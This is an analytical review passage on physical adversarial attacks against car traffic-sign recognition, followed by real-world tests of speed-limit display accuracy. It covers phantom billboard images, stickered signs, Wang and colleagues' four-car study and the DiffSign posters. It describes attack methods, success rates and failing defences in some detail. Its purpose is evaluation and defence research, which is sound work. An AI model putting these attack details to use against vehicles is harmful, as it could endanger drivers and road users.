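Accounts of the timing differ. According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), fooling the Tesla reliably took 0.42 seconds, and the eighth-of-a-second figure applied to the Mobileye unit. Both accounts could be true if the shorter image fooled the Tesla only some of the time. A driver watching the road could miss an image of either duration. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would capture about four frames in an eighth of a second and about 13 in 0.42 seconds.

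A system that accepts a sign after four frames, or even 13, does not wait for most of the frames in an approach lasting several seconds, contrary to what researchers assumed in the early debate about printed signs. These durations measure only how long an image had to last, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a passing car would react.

The most striking result involved a stop sign. A phantom speed limit would usually have a milder effect, but it could last longer because the car may keep the false limit after passing the billboard.

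These attacks use a picture of a road sign, with no adversarial pattern. The network recognises the picture as a road sign, as it was trained to, but the car then treats it as a physical sign beside the road. Hardening the network against adversarial patterns would therefore not help, and Nassi and colleagues proposed a separate phantom detector.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) returned to printed attacks. It found that the Mobileye 630 PRO ignored both the colour of a sign and its surroundings, so parts of a printed advertisement could be modified to pass for a road sign without using a real sign's colours. When fitted to a car, the unit reported the advertisement as a legitimate sign. A printed poster remains in place as evidence of the attack, but it works on every equipped car that passes and needs no access to a digital billboard.

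According to the abstract of the January 2020 version, which Paganini (2020) reproduces, one reason such attacks had not yet appeared outside research was that earlier methods exposed the attacker to discovery. An attacker who uses a billboard doesn't need to stand near the road, but must break into the billboard's system or get a doctored advertisement past its operator, and either may leave evidence.

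### A 40 km/h sign that the car did not display

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, returned to computed patterns but designed them for a detector instead of a classifier. They chose the 40 km/h sign because their test car recognised only speed limits and this sign often stands on motorway exit ramps in China, where missing it could be dangerous.

Their surrogate was YOLO v5, a later detector related to those in the early stop-sign tests. It produces 25,200 candidate boxes for each picture, most of them unrelated to the sign, so the method computes the pattern only from the boxes that overlap the sign. To hide the sign, it lowers the detector's confidence score for the presence of an object in these boxes. To cause a misreading, it keeps that score high and lowers the score for "40". The simulated views also include blur and low resolution, to imitate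 a moving camera and a distant sign.

The team made the altered signs to official specifications for size and material, then filmed them with phones in sun, under cloud and at night, collecting more than 100,000 frames. For the road test, they filmed from a vehicle moving at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, starting about 30 metres from the sign. They also ran footage of the signs through four other detectors trained on the same dataset of Chinese road scenes. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each attack worked.

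| Attack | YOLO v5, road test | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the 40 sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Make 40 read as anything else | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Make 40 read as 60 | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Make a meaningless pattern read as a limit of 5 | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |

Attacks that hid the sign transferred well, but attacks that turned 40 into 60 did not. Jia and colleagues explain that a hiding attack only has to destroy the features by which a network recognises a sign, while a targeted attack also has to imitate the features of another sign. Two networks may both fail to recognise a damaged 40 but classify it as different signs. Some of the failures also occurred because RetinaNet and CenterNet were generally poor at detecting small, distant signs.

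Even on YOLO v5, the attacks' success depended on lighting and sign height. At night, light reflected from the sign washed out the pattern, and the success rate of the untargeted misreading attack fell below 60% at 15 to 20 metres. With the sign mounted 1.5 metres high, the attack that turned 40 into 60 worked in only 3% of frames at 25 to 30 metres. Raising the sign to 5.5 metres increased this to 57%.

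The car test was much smaller than the rest of the study. The researchers drove a new 2021 model, which they did not name, past a clean 40 sign and two altered ones. One alteration was meant to hide the sign and the other to make the car misread it. The car displays a limit only after passing the sign. It displayed 40 after the clean sign but not after either altered one.

The paper does not report the number of passes in this test, so the attack's success rate on the car is unknown. The figures above 90% are for YOLO v5, not the car. The paper also does not report what the car displayed instead of 40. Because the car recognised only speed limits, the driver could not have told whether it had misread the sign as another type or missed it. The paper does not report trying the 40-to-60 attack on the car, so it offers no evidence that an attacker could make a production car display a false limit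 of their choice.

Even so, hiding a sign is harder than it may seem. On YOLO v5, the hiding attack failed in about 29 of 824 frames, and a car that needs only one good frame would probably have read the sign in one of those. The 2021 car did not read it, perhaps because it needed more than one frame, because the pattern worked even better on its network, or because the alteration simply made the sign unreadable. A control with a plain overlay could have tested the last explanation, but the paper mentions none. The attack later failed on four other cars, so its success on this one does not show that it works on cars in general.

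### Whether the affected systems are still in use

The vulnerable Teslas date from September 2014 to October 2016. Stumpf estimated in 2020 that about 50,000 of them existed. Cars often stay in use for ten to twelve years, so many of these are probably still on the road in 2026, though fewer than in 2020. Owners cannot easily upgrade them, because later versions of Autopilot need different cameras and computers.

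McAfee informed Tesla in September 2019 and Mobileye in October. Both companies thanked the team, but neither announced plans to correct the existing system. MIT Technology Review reports that Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye said that more recent versions of its camera dealt with the problem, which is consistent with the result on the 2020 car. The company did not explain how, so outsiders cannot tell whether it improved the reading of digits, added a check on implausible limits, or did something else.

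The EyeQ3 also went into cars from Audi, Mazda, Nissan and others. Stumpf put the number of vehicles with it at up to 5.7 million, of which Teslas are only a small part. He subtracted the 3 million Mobileye-equipped vehicles on the road in 2014 from the 8.7 million chips he believed the company had shipped by 2018. The estimate may be far too low, since it is hard to reconcile with McAfee's figure of more than 40 million vehicles with Mobileye cameras in early 2020. Stumpf found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on these other makes. Their cameras might well misread the sign, but whether the cars would then accelerate depends on each maker's cruise control.

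Tesla replaced the Mobileye camera with its own system in October 2016, and by early 2020 its newest cars did not appear to read traffic signs at all. Without that function, they no longer had the weakness. The function has since returned, as shown by Wang and colleagues' description of Tesla's automatic response to signs, but it runs on different software, so the tape test does not show whether it is vulnerable.

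The phantom tests involved newer Teslas, many of which remain in use. Tesla updates their software remotely, so the cars may no longer behave as they did in 2020. The printed advertisement fooled a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit, in 2022, so any changes Mobileye had made to the product since the phantom study did not stop this variant of the attack.

Neither the Harman team nor Jia and colleagues named the make or model of the cars they tested. Owners therefore cannot find out whether their own car is affected, and outside researchers cannot buy the same car to check whether its maker has corrected the fault.

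## Tests across several production cars

The single-car demonstrations did not show whether any attack would work on cars in general. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the same altered signs on four production cars of different makes and judged each attack by what the driver would see on the display.

### Four cars and twelve altered signs

The cars were from model years 2023 and 2024. To keep them anonymous, the researchers listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but tested only four of them, which they call C1 to C4 without saying which is which. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

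Wang's team concentrated on hiding attacks and chose three that had already transferred to an unfamiliar model in physical tests. RP2 is the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method. SIB is a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues. FTE is Jia and colleagues' attack, which had hidden a 40 km/h sign from a 2021 car. None of the three groups had released its code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original authors. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (originally 98.8%), so poor copying is unlikely to explain the later results.

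The researchers computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, producing 12 altered signs. They tested these on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, driving towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. Each car made three passes of every sign whose type it could read. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the correct sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign. Maps do not include signs on a car-park roof, so the cars could not have got the right answer from a map.

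| Car | Sign | Altered signs that worked | Remembered a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Every car displayed the clean signs in every run. The tests covered five pairings of car and sign, each with six stickered versions and three runs per version, for a total of 30 combinations and 90 runs. Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes were against C2's recognition of stop signs, one with RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB computed on YOLO v5. The overall success rate of 6.67% therefore combines 2 of 12 combinations for stop signs with 0 of 18 for speed limits.

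In all 54 runs with stickers on the speed-limit sign, the car displayed the correct limit of 25. Any other number would have counted as a successful attack.

Earlier results on research models poorly predicted which attacks would work on these cars. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, but never worked on any of the four cars. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but one version of it worked on C2 every time. Wang and colleagues could not explain why C2 was so easy to fool, but they speculate that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that production cars use older network designs because new ones take years to reach the market.

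The paper mentions no control test with plain stickers of the same size. But four other stickered signs failed to fool C2's stop-sign recognition, which makes it less likely that the two successes came merely from covering part of the sign.

### What three runs can establish

Three identical results are enough to calculate which success rates are compatible with them. Wang and colleagues argue only that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination, because its three runs did not vary. If an attack works on a share p of passes, the chance that it fails three times in a row is (1 − p)³, which drops to 5% when p is 63%. With the usual 95% confidence, three failures therefore rule out only success rates above 63%. By the same reasoning, three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%.

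The 54 failures with speed limits are stronger evidence when taken together. If every run had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be at most about 5%. But the runs involved only six altered signs and three cars, and repeated passes of one car past one sign tend to end the same way. Treating each of the 18 sign-car combinations as a single trial raises the upper limit to 15%, and treating each sign as one trial raises it to 39%. The results are good evidence that these attacks do not work on most cars, but weaker evidence that someone who made many more such stickers would never find one that worked.

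In earlier tests, Jia and colleagues tried each attack on their 2021 car only once, as they confirmed to Wang's team. One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, so the apparent conflict between the two studies may be partly due to chance. The studies also used different cars and signs.

The cars were tested at 5 mph, the speed limit of the car park, which may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If a sticker hid the sign in 90% of one-second periods, and the periods were independent, it would hide the sign throughout 73% of three-second approaches but only 10% of 22-second ones. The true difference is probably smaller, because a slow car's camera captures nearly the same picture many times, and motion blur at higher speeds can weaken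 a pattern. Still, an attack that failed in the car park might work on a road.

More runs would also have been difficult. Testing 14 signs three times each took over two hours per car, partly because someone had to take down each pattern and put up the next. The researchers estimate that 30 passes per sign would take at least 10 hours, during which the light would change completely.

The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because it includes all sales of the five brands on the anonymised list. The team tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and a brand may use different cameras in different models.

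### How a car remembers a sign

To find out why so many attacks had failed, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with ordinary signs. As their conference slides illustrate, they parked the car, displayed a sign at the roadside ahead for one second, and then hid it. They waited up to a minute before driving past the place where the sign had been. They also tried displaying the sign for three seconds, and waiting 20 or 40 seconds.

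A car that had stored a speed limit would display it when it passed the empty spot. A car that had stored a stop sign would display it immediately, keep it on the display during the wait, and remove it at the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved this way in all 72 trials, while C1 did so in none of its 18.

These results are the evidence for the spatial memorisation mentioned earlier, since a minute is far longer than ordinary object tracking lasts. Such a memory is useful because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and showing a higher limit as soon as the car read the sign would encourage the driver to speed up too early. In the tests, the new limit always appeared when the car was about halfway past the sign. The car presumably estimates the sign's position and then tracks its own movement, but its maker has not published the method.

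The experiment is convincing evidence that three of the four cars have such a memory, but it is less clear how many of the failed attacks the memory explains. Wang and colleagues call it a possible major factor, yet all six altered stop signs also failed on C1, which showed no such memory. C3 and C4 may have read the altered sign correctly for a moment and stored it, or the stickers may never have hidden the sign.

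A variation of the same experiment, which the paper does not report, could separate these explanations. Researchers could show a parked car an altered sign for one second at each of several distances, then drive it past the spot to see whether it had stored the limit. If the car stored the limit from only one distance, memory would explain the failure, but if it stored the limit from every distance, the attack did not transfer.

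### From single frames to a whole approach

Where in the approach an attack works matters for a car with this kind of memory. Suppose a hiding attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. It succeeds in 50% of frames, but the car reads the sign in the first half and remembers it, so the attack fails every time. An appearing attack with the same pattern would work every time, because the car would store the false sign in the second half.

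Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two formulas that estimate the success rate over a whole approach. SysHA is for hiding attacks and SysAA is for appearing attacks:

SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

with k = d / (n · v · t)

Here d is the distance from which the model can recognise a clean sign. The researchers divide this distance into n equal stretches. For each one, they measure the share of frames in which the attack works, giving f₁ to fₙ. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time in which it can store a sign. The car therefore has one opportunity to store the sign in each distance v · t, which the researchers call a memory segment. The approach contains d / (v · t) memory segments, and the exponent k is the number in each stretch.

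A car that can recognise a sign from 50 metres, travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and needs one second to store a sign passes through five memory segments as it approaches. If the researchers also measured five stretches, k is 1. A hiding attack that works 80% of the time in each segment has to work in all five, so it succeeds in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of approaches. An appearing attack only has to work in one segment. If it works 20% of the time in each, it fails in all five in 33% of approaches and succeeds in the other 67%.

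If the car needs only half a second to store a sign, there are ten segments, so the success rate falls to 11% for the hiding attack and rises to 89% for the appearing attack. Halving the car's speed would have the same effect.

The success rates of the hiding and appearing attacks differ most when each attack has a 50% chance of working in each segment. With five segments, the hiding attack then succeeds in 3% of approaches and the appearing attack in 97%. The paper gives this gap of 93.8 percentage points as a minimum in some places, but it is the maximum for five segments.

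### How far to trust the formulas

The formulas assume that segments are independent, but the same sticker, camera and light are present throughout an approach, so an attack that works in one segment is more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, where an attack works in either every segment or none, the hiding attack in the example would succeed in 80% of approaches instead of 33%, and the appearing attack in 20% instead of 67%. With weaker dependence, the rates lie between these values.

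The formulas also use the per-frame success rate as the chance of success for a whole segment. Suppose a one-second segment contains 20 independent frames and a sticker hides the sign in 80% of frames. If the car needed to recognize the sign in only one frame, the sticker would hide it for the whole second only about 1% of the time. If the car needed to recognize it in 20 frames in a row, the sticker would almost always succeed. The formulas rest on the implicit assumption that all frames within a segment succeed or fail together, while frames in neighbouring segments are independent. Real frames are unlikely to follow such a sharp division.

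The paper proves that SysAA is at least as high as SysHA when the two attacks have the same success rate in every segment. This holds even if the results in different segments aren't independent, because an attack can never be more likely to work in every segment than in at least one. The formulas are therefore reliable for determining which kind of attack benefits from the car's memory, but much less reliable for estimating how large the benefit is.

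The test on C2 shows how poorly an average over research models can predict the result on a particular car. On six research models, the three hiding attacks succeeded in an average of 39% of frames. The team measured this over 30 metres, which a car covers in about 13 seconds at 5 mph. If each second is one segment, an attack with a 39% chance of success in each segment would succeed in all of them in about three approaches in a million. Two of the altered signs worked on C2 in all three attempts, so they must have worked almost continuously on that car, although similar attacks worked only some of the time on research models.

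### Published attacks recalculated

The team printed the attacks on stop signs, measured them outdoors from 0 to 30 metres, and applied the formulas. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. Each cell in the table shows the share of frames in which the attack worked, followed by the estimate for a whole approach.

| Attack | White-box | Transfer to six other models |
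|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | 56.8% → 6.6% | 42.6% → 14.5% |
| SIB, hiding | 87.1% → 45.1% | 38.9% → 12.4% |
| FTE, hiding | 47.5% → 5.2% | 35.7% → 11.0% |
| SIB, appearing | 29.1% → 87.6% | 31.7% → 64.2% |

In the white-box test, SIB's appearing attack is about twice as effective as its hiding attack over a car's whole approach to a sign, although the hiding attack is three times as effective when measured by frames.

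A hiding attack can fail because it is weak over one part of the car's approach to the sign. In the white-box test, RP2 worked in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. This is why its estimated success over the whole approach is so low, even lower than in the transfer tests on other models.

The low white-box figure for FTE does not show that the attack is ineffective against speed-limit signs. The rebuilt version had worked 98.7% of the time under the original conditions, but only 47.5% of the time in this measurement. An attack that worked in 98.7% of frames at every distance would still succeed in about 94% of approaches with five segments. The change of sign may account for some of the drop, because Jia and colleagues had developed their hiding attack for a speed-limit sign and the recalculation used a stop sign.

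According to the formulas, some refinements barely improve the overall success of appearing attacks. SIB nests one pattern inside another so that the poster works both near and far. When Wang's team applied this design to RP2, the average success rate per frame rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, but the estimated success rate over the car's whole approach only rose from 98.2% to 100%.

### When the car reads two different limits

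The four-car study did not test misclassification attacks. Their success would depend on how the car handles conflicting readings of the same sign.

Suppose a car misreads an altered 50 sign as 80 in 90% of approaches when it is far away, but in only 20% when it is close. If the car keeps its first reading, it will display 80 in about 90% of approaches. If later readings replace earlier ones, it will display 80 in about 20%. A car could also choose the most frequent reading or the one with the highest confidence, which would give yet another result.

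Whether a car relies on its first or last reading of a sign determines which distance matters to an attacker. On the low-mounted sign in the study by Jia and colleagues, turning 40 into 60 rarely worked from far away. This would seriously hinder an attacker if the first reading counted, but might not matter if the last one did. Such attacks reliably fooled a production car in the Harman test, but the test did not show which reading that car relied on.

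Researchers could use signs without adversarial patterns to find the rule that determines which speed limit a car displays when one sign replaces another. They could show a parked car a 50 sign, replace it with an 80 sign in the same place, and drive past to see which limit appears. Wang and colleagues leave misclassification to future work.

### A poster made with an image generator

The four-car study used the formula to estimate the success of appearing attacks but did not try them on the cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested such attacks on two other systems. Its method, DiffSign, produces posters that look like graffiti, logos or cartoons but that a detector classifies as a sign chosen by the attacker. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study.

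DiffSign uses a text-to-image model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that matches a written description. The method repeatedly adjusts this process to raise a surrogate detector's score for the chosen sign. It also raises a second score, which measures how well the picture matches a description that leaves out the real sign's features, such as the word "STOP", so the result might be a red shape with a ghost painted on it.

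Chinese speed-limit signs caused difficulty because the generator contained little information about them. Posters generated from noise fooled the surrogate in only 14.6% of simulated views. When the process started from a picture of a real 5 km/h sign and replaced the number, the rate was 82.5%. Without the detector's guidance, the rate was 0.3%, so some resemblance to a sign was not enough to fool the surrogate.

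The team also removed individual features from descriptions of a stop sign to find out which ones people and the detector relied on. Without the text, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector still did so in 82% of cases. Removing the shape reduced the detector's rate to 62%. A poster without the text can therefore register as a stop sign with the detector even though most people would not recognise it as one.

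In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of genuine signs. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, though this was higher than the 12% to 18% for three earlier attacks that also left out the sign's text. The published figures combine stop signs and speed limits, so it is unclear how many people would mistake the 5 km/h poster for a real limit.

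For outdoor tests on research models, Ma and colleagues printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. The surrogate model used to design the posters classified the speed-limit poster as 5 km/h in 97.7% of frames in sun, 98.8% under cloud and 96.6% at night. The stop-sign poster was less reliable, working in 85.4% of frames in sun and 47.8% at night. On a sunny day, the speed-limit poster also worked against Faster R-CNN, which the team had not used to design it, in 84% of frames.

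### Two production systems and a 97% success rate

Ma and colleagues then tested two cars from leading brands, which they do not name. One car could not recognise stop signs, so the main target was the 5 km/h limit. They also tried to make a car display a "Children Crossing" warning. On a sunny afternoon, they placed the posters directly ahead of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario. Someone in the back seat watched the dashboard and central screen. After each run, the team moved the car away from the site to make sure the previous sign was no longer in its memory.

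The posters worked in 97% of runs. The researchers did not report the number of scenarios, the speeds, the distances, or the rates for each car and sign. With ten runs per scenario, 97% could mean 29 successes in 30 runs. If that was the total and the runs were independent, the true rate for these posters and cars would be at least 85%, with 95% confidence. The result is much firmer than one from three runs, but it covers only two cars and two signs, and the researchers warn that it may not apply to other models.

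The car test measured only what appeared on the display. In a computer simulation, the stop-sign poster made a virtual self-driving car stop in all ten trials, while earlier posters never did because the car recognised them too late to react. These included SIB's poster, even though the formula had given SIB's appearing attack a high chance of success over an approach. SysAA includes readings from the last memory segment, but a car cannot stop for a sign it notices only as it passes. A false speed limit can still work when recognised this late, because the car displays and applies a limit only after passing the sign.

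### Whether memory explains the contrast

The hiding attacks worked in 6.67% of combinations and DiffSign in 97% of runs. Spatial memorisation predicts a difference in this direction, but the hiding attacks also fooled research models less often, transferring in about 39% of frames compared with 84% for DiffSign's speed-limit poster.

The formulas give rough estimates for an approach with five segments. An appearing attack that worked in 39% of segments would succeed in 92% of approaches, nearly as often as DiffSign did, so memory could explain most of DiffSign's success. A hiding attack that worked in 84% of segments would succeed in 42% of approaches. The hiding attacks succeeded far less often than that on the four cars, so poor transfer probably contributed to their failure.

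These calculations depend on the same doubtful assumption of independence, and the studies used different cars, signs and methods of making the patterns. DiffSign worked in nearly every frame on its own surrogate model, and if it did so on the cars, it would have succeeded even without sign memory. A fair comparison would use one method to make both a hiding and an appearing attack, then test both on the same cars, including one like C1 that has no sign memory.

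### Defences tested against the posters

Ma and colleagues also tested several defences on research models, but not on the two cars. Some defences alter the camera image before the network processes it, for example by compressing it, blurring it or adding noise. When applied strongly, most of these reduced the attack's success but did not stop it. Reducing the number of colour levels did not help.

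Other defences look for suspicious patches in the picture and remove them. With NAPGuard, the model still detected 97% of genuine signs, but the attack worked 83% of the time, about as often as in simulations without a defence. SAC reduced the rate to 58%. NutNet reduced it to 44%, but left the model able to detect only 4% of genuine signs, which makes it useless in a car. The researchers think that posters made with an image generator look too much like ordinary pictures for such defences to distinguish them reliably.

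A car's memory for signs makes partial protection against appearing attacks less useful. If a defence reduces the success rate to 44% in each of five independent segments, the car still stores the false sign in 94% of approaches. Memory makes partial protection against hiding attacks more useful, because a defence only has to reveal the real sign long enough for the car to store it once.

ContraNet, which checks whether a picture's content fits the label the network gave it, detected the posters without text but missed those with text, even text that people might not be able to read. Ma and colleagues suggest training recognition models to rely more on a sign's text. An attacker would then have to make the text more legible, and more people would notice that the poster looked like a road sign.

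## Speed-limit misreadings in ordinary driving

When Wang and colleagues drove production cars past clean signs on a car-park roof, the cars displayed the right sign every time. Recognition is harder on public roads. In a British road test published in June 2026, with no attacker involved, the best of three cars was wrong at about one in ten speed-limit changes, and the worst at about one in four.

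### What a car must achieve for EU approval

The European Commission's rules for ISA include a road test in which the car must have the right limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads. The drive covers 400 km of public road, with at least a quarter of the distance on each type and at least 15% in the dark. Testers may stop after 300 km if the score has varied by no more than 5% either way over the last 50 km. The manufacturer, the technical service and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand.

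The score is the distance driven with the correct limit, divided by the total distance. Some limits depend on the weather or the time of day. A car that cannot account for such a condition may assume the most common one, and the distance counts as correct even when that assumption is wrong. The rules do not specify how testers establish the true limit.

A score based on distance gives a long stretch of motorway far more weight than a short stretch through a village. Suppose half of a route is motorway with a single limit, and the other half is 20 stretches of equal length, ten in towns and ten on country roads, each with a new limit. A car that misreads two of the ten limits in each group has the right limit for 80% of the distance in towns, 80% on country roads and 90% overall. It passes, although it has misread 4 of the 21 limits, or 19%. If the misread stretches are shorter than the rest,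 a car can misread even more of them and still pass.

### Three cars on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested how accurately cars display speed limits. Its team spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 over a little more than 4,500 miles (7,200 km) of varied roads, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Whenever the limit changed, the team recorded whether the car displayed the new one. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* adds that the team allowed delays of up to two seconds, as the EU rules do.

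| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars were correct over more than 90% of the distance, the EU's threshold. The BMW was wrong at nearly 10% of speed-limit changes but over less than 2% of the distance, so most of its errors must have been brief.

These error rates include both changes that the car missed and changes where it displayed a wrong number, which are called hiding and misclassification when an attack causes them. The rates apply to the whole system rather than the camera alone, because the map may have corrected the camera or the other way round. The published accounts do not give the number of changes on the route or explain how Thatcham established the true limit. If the reference data were wrong, a correct reading by the car would be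 counted as an error.

The errors also differed in size, so the car that made the fewest may not have made the least dangerous ones. Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW was much further from the correct number.

All three cars displayed limits that are not legal in the UK. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that Thatcham saw multiple instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The cars therefore did not reliably reject limits that are implausible on any British road, a weakness similar to that of the 2016 Teslas that accepted 85 mph from a taped sign. Thatcham warns that cruise control can brake or accelerate harshly if it adopts an implausible limit, but the published accounts do not report how often this happened.

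### How Euro NCAP scores speed information

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, began checking the accuracy of speed-limit displays much more thoroughly in 2026. Its earlier test route was only 100 km long. Autocar notes that Euro NCAP had given an "adequate" rating to the speed assistance of both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating covers the i5. Thatcham later found a difference of 16 percentage points between the MG and the i5 at changes of limit.

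The new route is at least 2,000 km long and crosses three to five countries. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* explains that each car carries lidar, radar and cameras to establish the true speed limits. The testers also use map data and satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm, according to What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*. This reference for the true limits is much better documented than Thatcham's.

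Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) awards two points for speed-limit accuracy measured by distance and two for accuracy measured by event. The threshold is 80% for both, apparently with a tolerance of 10% for events. At least 60% of the route in each country is on highways and 5% to 10% is on urban roads, so the distance score depends mainly on accuracy on highways.

The event score treats a change in the real limit or on the car's display as an event, so it covers false limits as well as missed ones. For example, if a car suddenly displays 30 on a road where the limit has not changed, that counts as an error. The car can also earn credit for ignoring a sign that applies only in snow or to other types of vehicle. The score includes only the kinds of speed limit that the manufacturer claims the car can handle.

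Euro NCAP's protocol awards up to eight points for a cruise control that takes its speed from the displayed limit, twice as many as for the accuracy of that limit. The manufacturer decides whether the driver has to confirm the new speed. If the new speed is higher than the car's current speed, the car must start to accelerate when traffic allows. Euro NCAP therefore rewards a type of function that can make a car go faster when the displayed limit is falsely high.

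The first results vary widely. Euro NCAP (2026) reports that the AION UT, a Chinese electric hatchback, recognised limits with 68% accuracy, but does not specify whether this is by distance or by event. The BMW X5 was correct in 91% of cases and apparently over 97% of the distance in Spain, Italy and France, according to ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026). The XPENG X9, a Chinese people carrier, failed the speed-limit test because it could not cope with temporary signs, according to 24tv.ua's *Чому Euro NCAP почав жорстко карати за сенсорні екрани в авто*.

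Both the AION and the XPENG still received five stars. What Car? had reported that a car needed to score at least 80%, with a 10% tolerance, to receive five stars, but the AION's result contradicts this. Buyers therefore cannot infer from a five-star rating that a car displays speed limits accurately.

### Causes, and which ones resemble an attack

Some errors occur when the camera correctly reads a sign that does not apply to the car. The British consumer organisation Which? lists signs for parallel roads and unofficial signs among the causes of wrong limits. The 5, 10 and 15 mph readings in Thatcham's test may have come from signs on private land, though a limit of 100 is harder to explain that way. Some lorries and coaches in Europe have round stickers on the back showing their own maximum speed, which a camera could also mistake for roadside signs.

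In these errors, as in the phantom attacks, the network reads the number correctly but the car wrongly applies the limit. A car that adopts the limit from a neighbouring slip road would probably also adopt one from a counterfeit sign. According to the preamble to the European Commission's rules, a real numerical sign should always take precedence over other information in the car. This is sensible at roadworks, where the map is often out of date, but a car that applies the rule strictly would also follow a misplaced or counterfeit sign when the map is correct.

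Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla had trouble with LED speed-limit signs. Many such signs flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure may catch some of the lights while they are off and record only part of the number. The effect resembles a hiding attack, or a misclassification attack if the remaining lights look like another number. The error is also harder to correct with map data, since the limit on an electronic sign can change from one hour to the next.

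Dirt, leaves, snow and damage are the closest natural counterparts to sticker attacks, because they cover or alter part of the sign. The EU's approval tests exclude signs affected in these ways, as well as fog, heavy rain and snowfall that affect visibility. Neither Thatcham's nor Euro NCAP's published results give separate error rates for these conditions. Real leaves and damage are not placed deliberately, unlike the leaves in Etim and Szefer's tests, but a country has so many signs that some will have damage in a place that causes a misreading.

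Errors from outdated or incomplete maps do not resemble any attack on a sign. Al-Ani said the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was worse. The EU rules require manufacturers to keep ISA accurate for at least 14 years after they build the car. If the system uses a map, owners must receive map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. After that the manufacturer may charge a reasonable fee, so some older cars will probably have outdated maps.

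None of these causes involves a pattern computed to fool the system. A car that reads signs well on ordinary roads may therefore still be vulnerable to such a pattern, as some accurate research models were.

Everyday errors also affect how to interpret attack tests. The MG misread roughly 26% of limits. If those errors were random, it would get three in a row wrong about 2% of the time without any attack, and the BMW would do so about 0.1% of the time. But errors are not random, because a car that misreads a sign once will often misread it again. Three failures at an altered sign are therefore convincing only if the car reads a clean sign correctly in the same place and light, which is why Wang and colleagues' runs with clean signs matter.

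### How drivers respond

Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. Among users of speed assistance, 46% switched it off at least some of the time. This was the highest figure for any of the five driver-assistance functions in the survey, ahead of lane-keeping assistance at 42%.

Thatcham blames inaccuracy for drivers switching off speed assistance. Al-Ani said of the MG's results, "This is exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". The survey offers only limited support for this, because most drivers who had disabled speed assistance said they felt they did not need it. By contrast, half of those who switched off lane-keeping assistance found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Wrong limits may still help make speed assistance seem unnecessary, since a driver who often has to check the signs anyway gains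 little from the display.

Other evidence is consistent with accuracy playing a role but does not measure that role. National Highways' *Influencing the uptake of in-vehicle safety technologies and quantifying impacts* reports that some drivers disable systems they find intrusive. In a University of Sheffield study described in Road Safety GB's *UK drivers encouraged to use ISA in vehicles*, drivers supported ISA if they could override it and the infrastructure was reliable enough for it to work.

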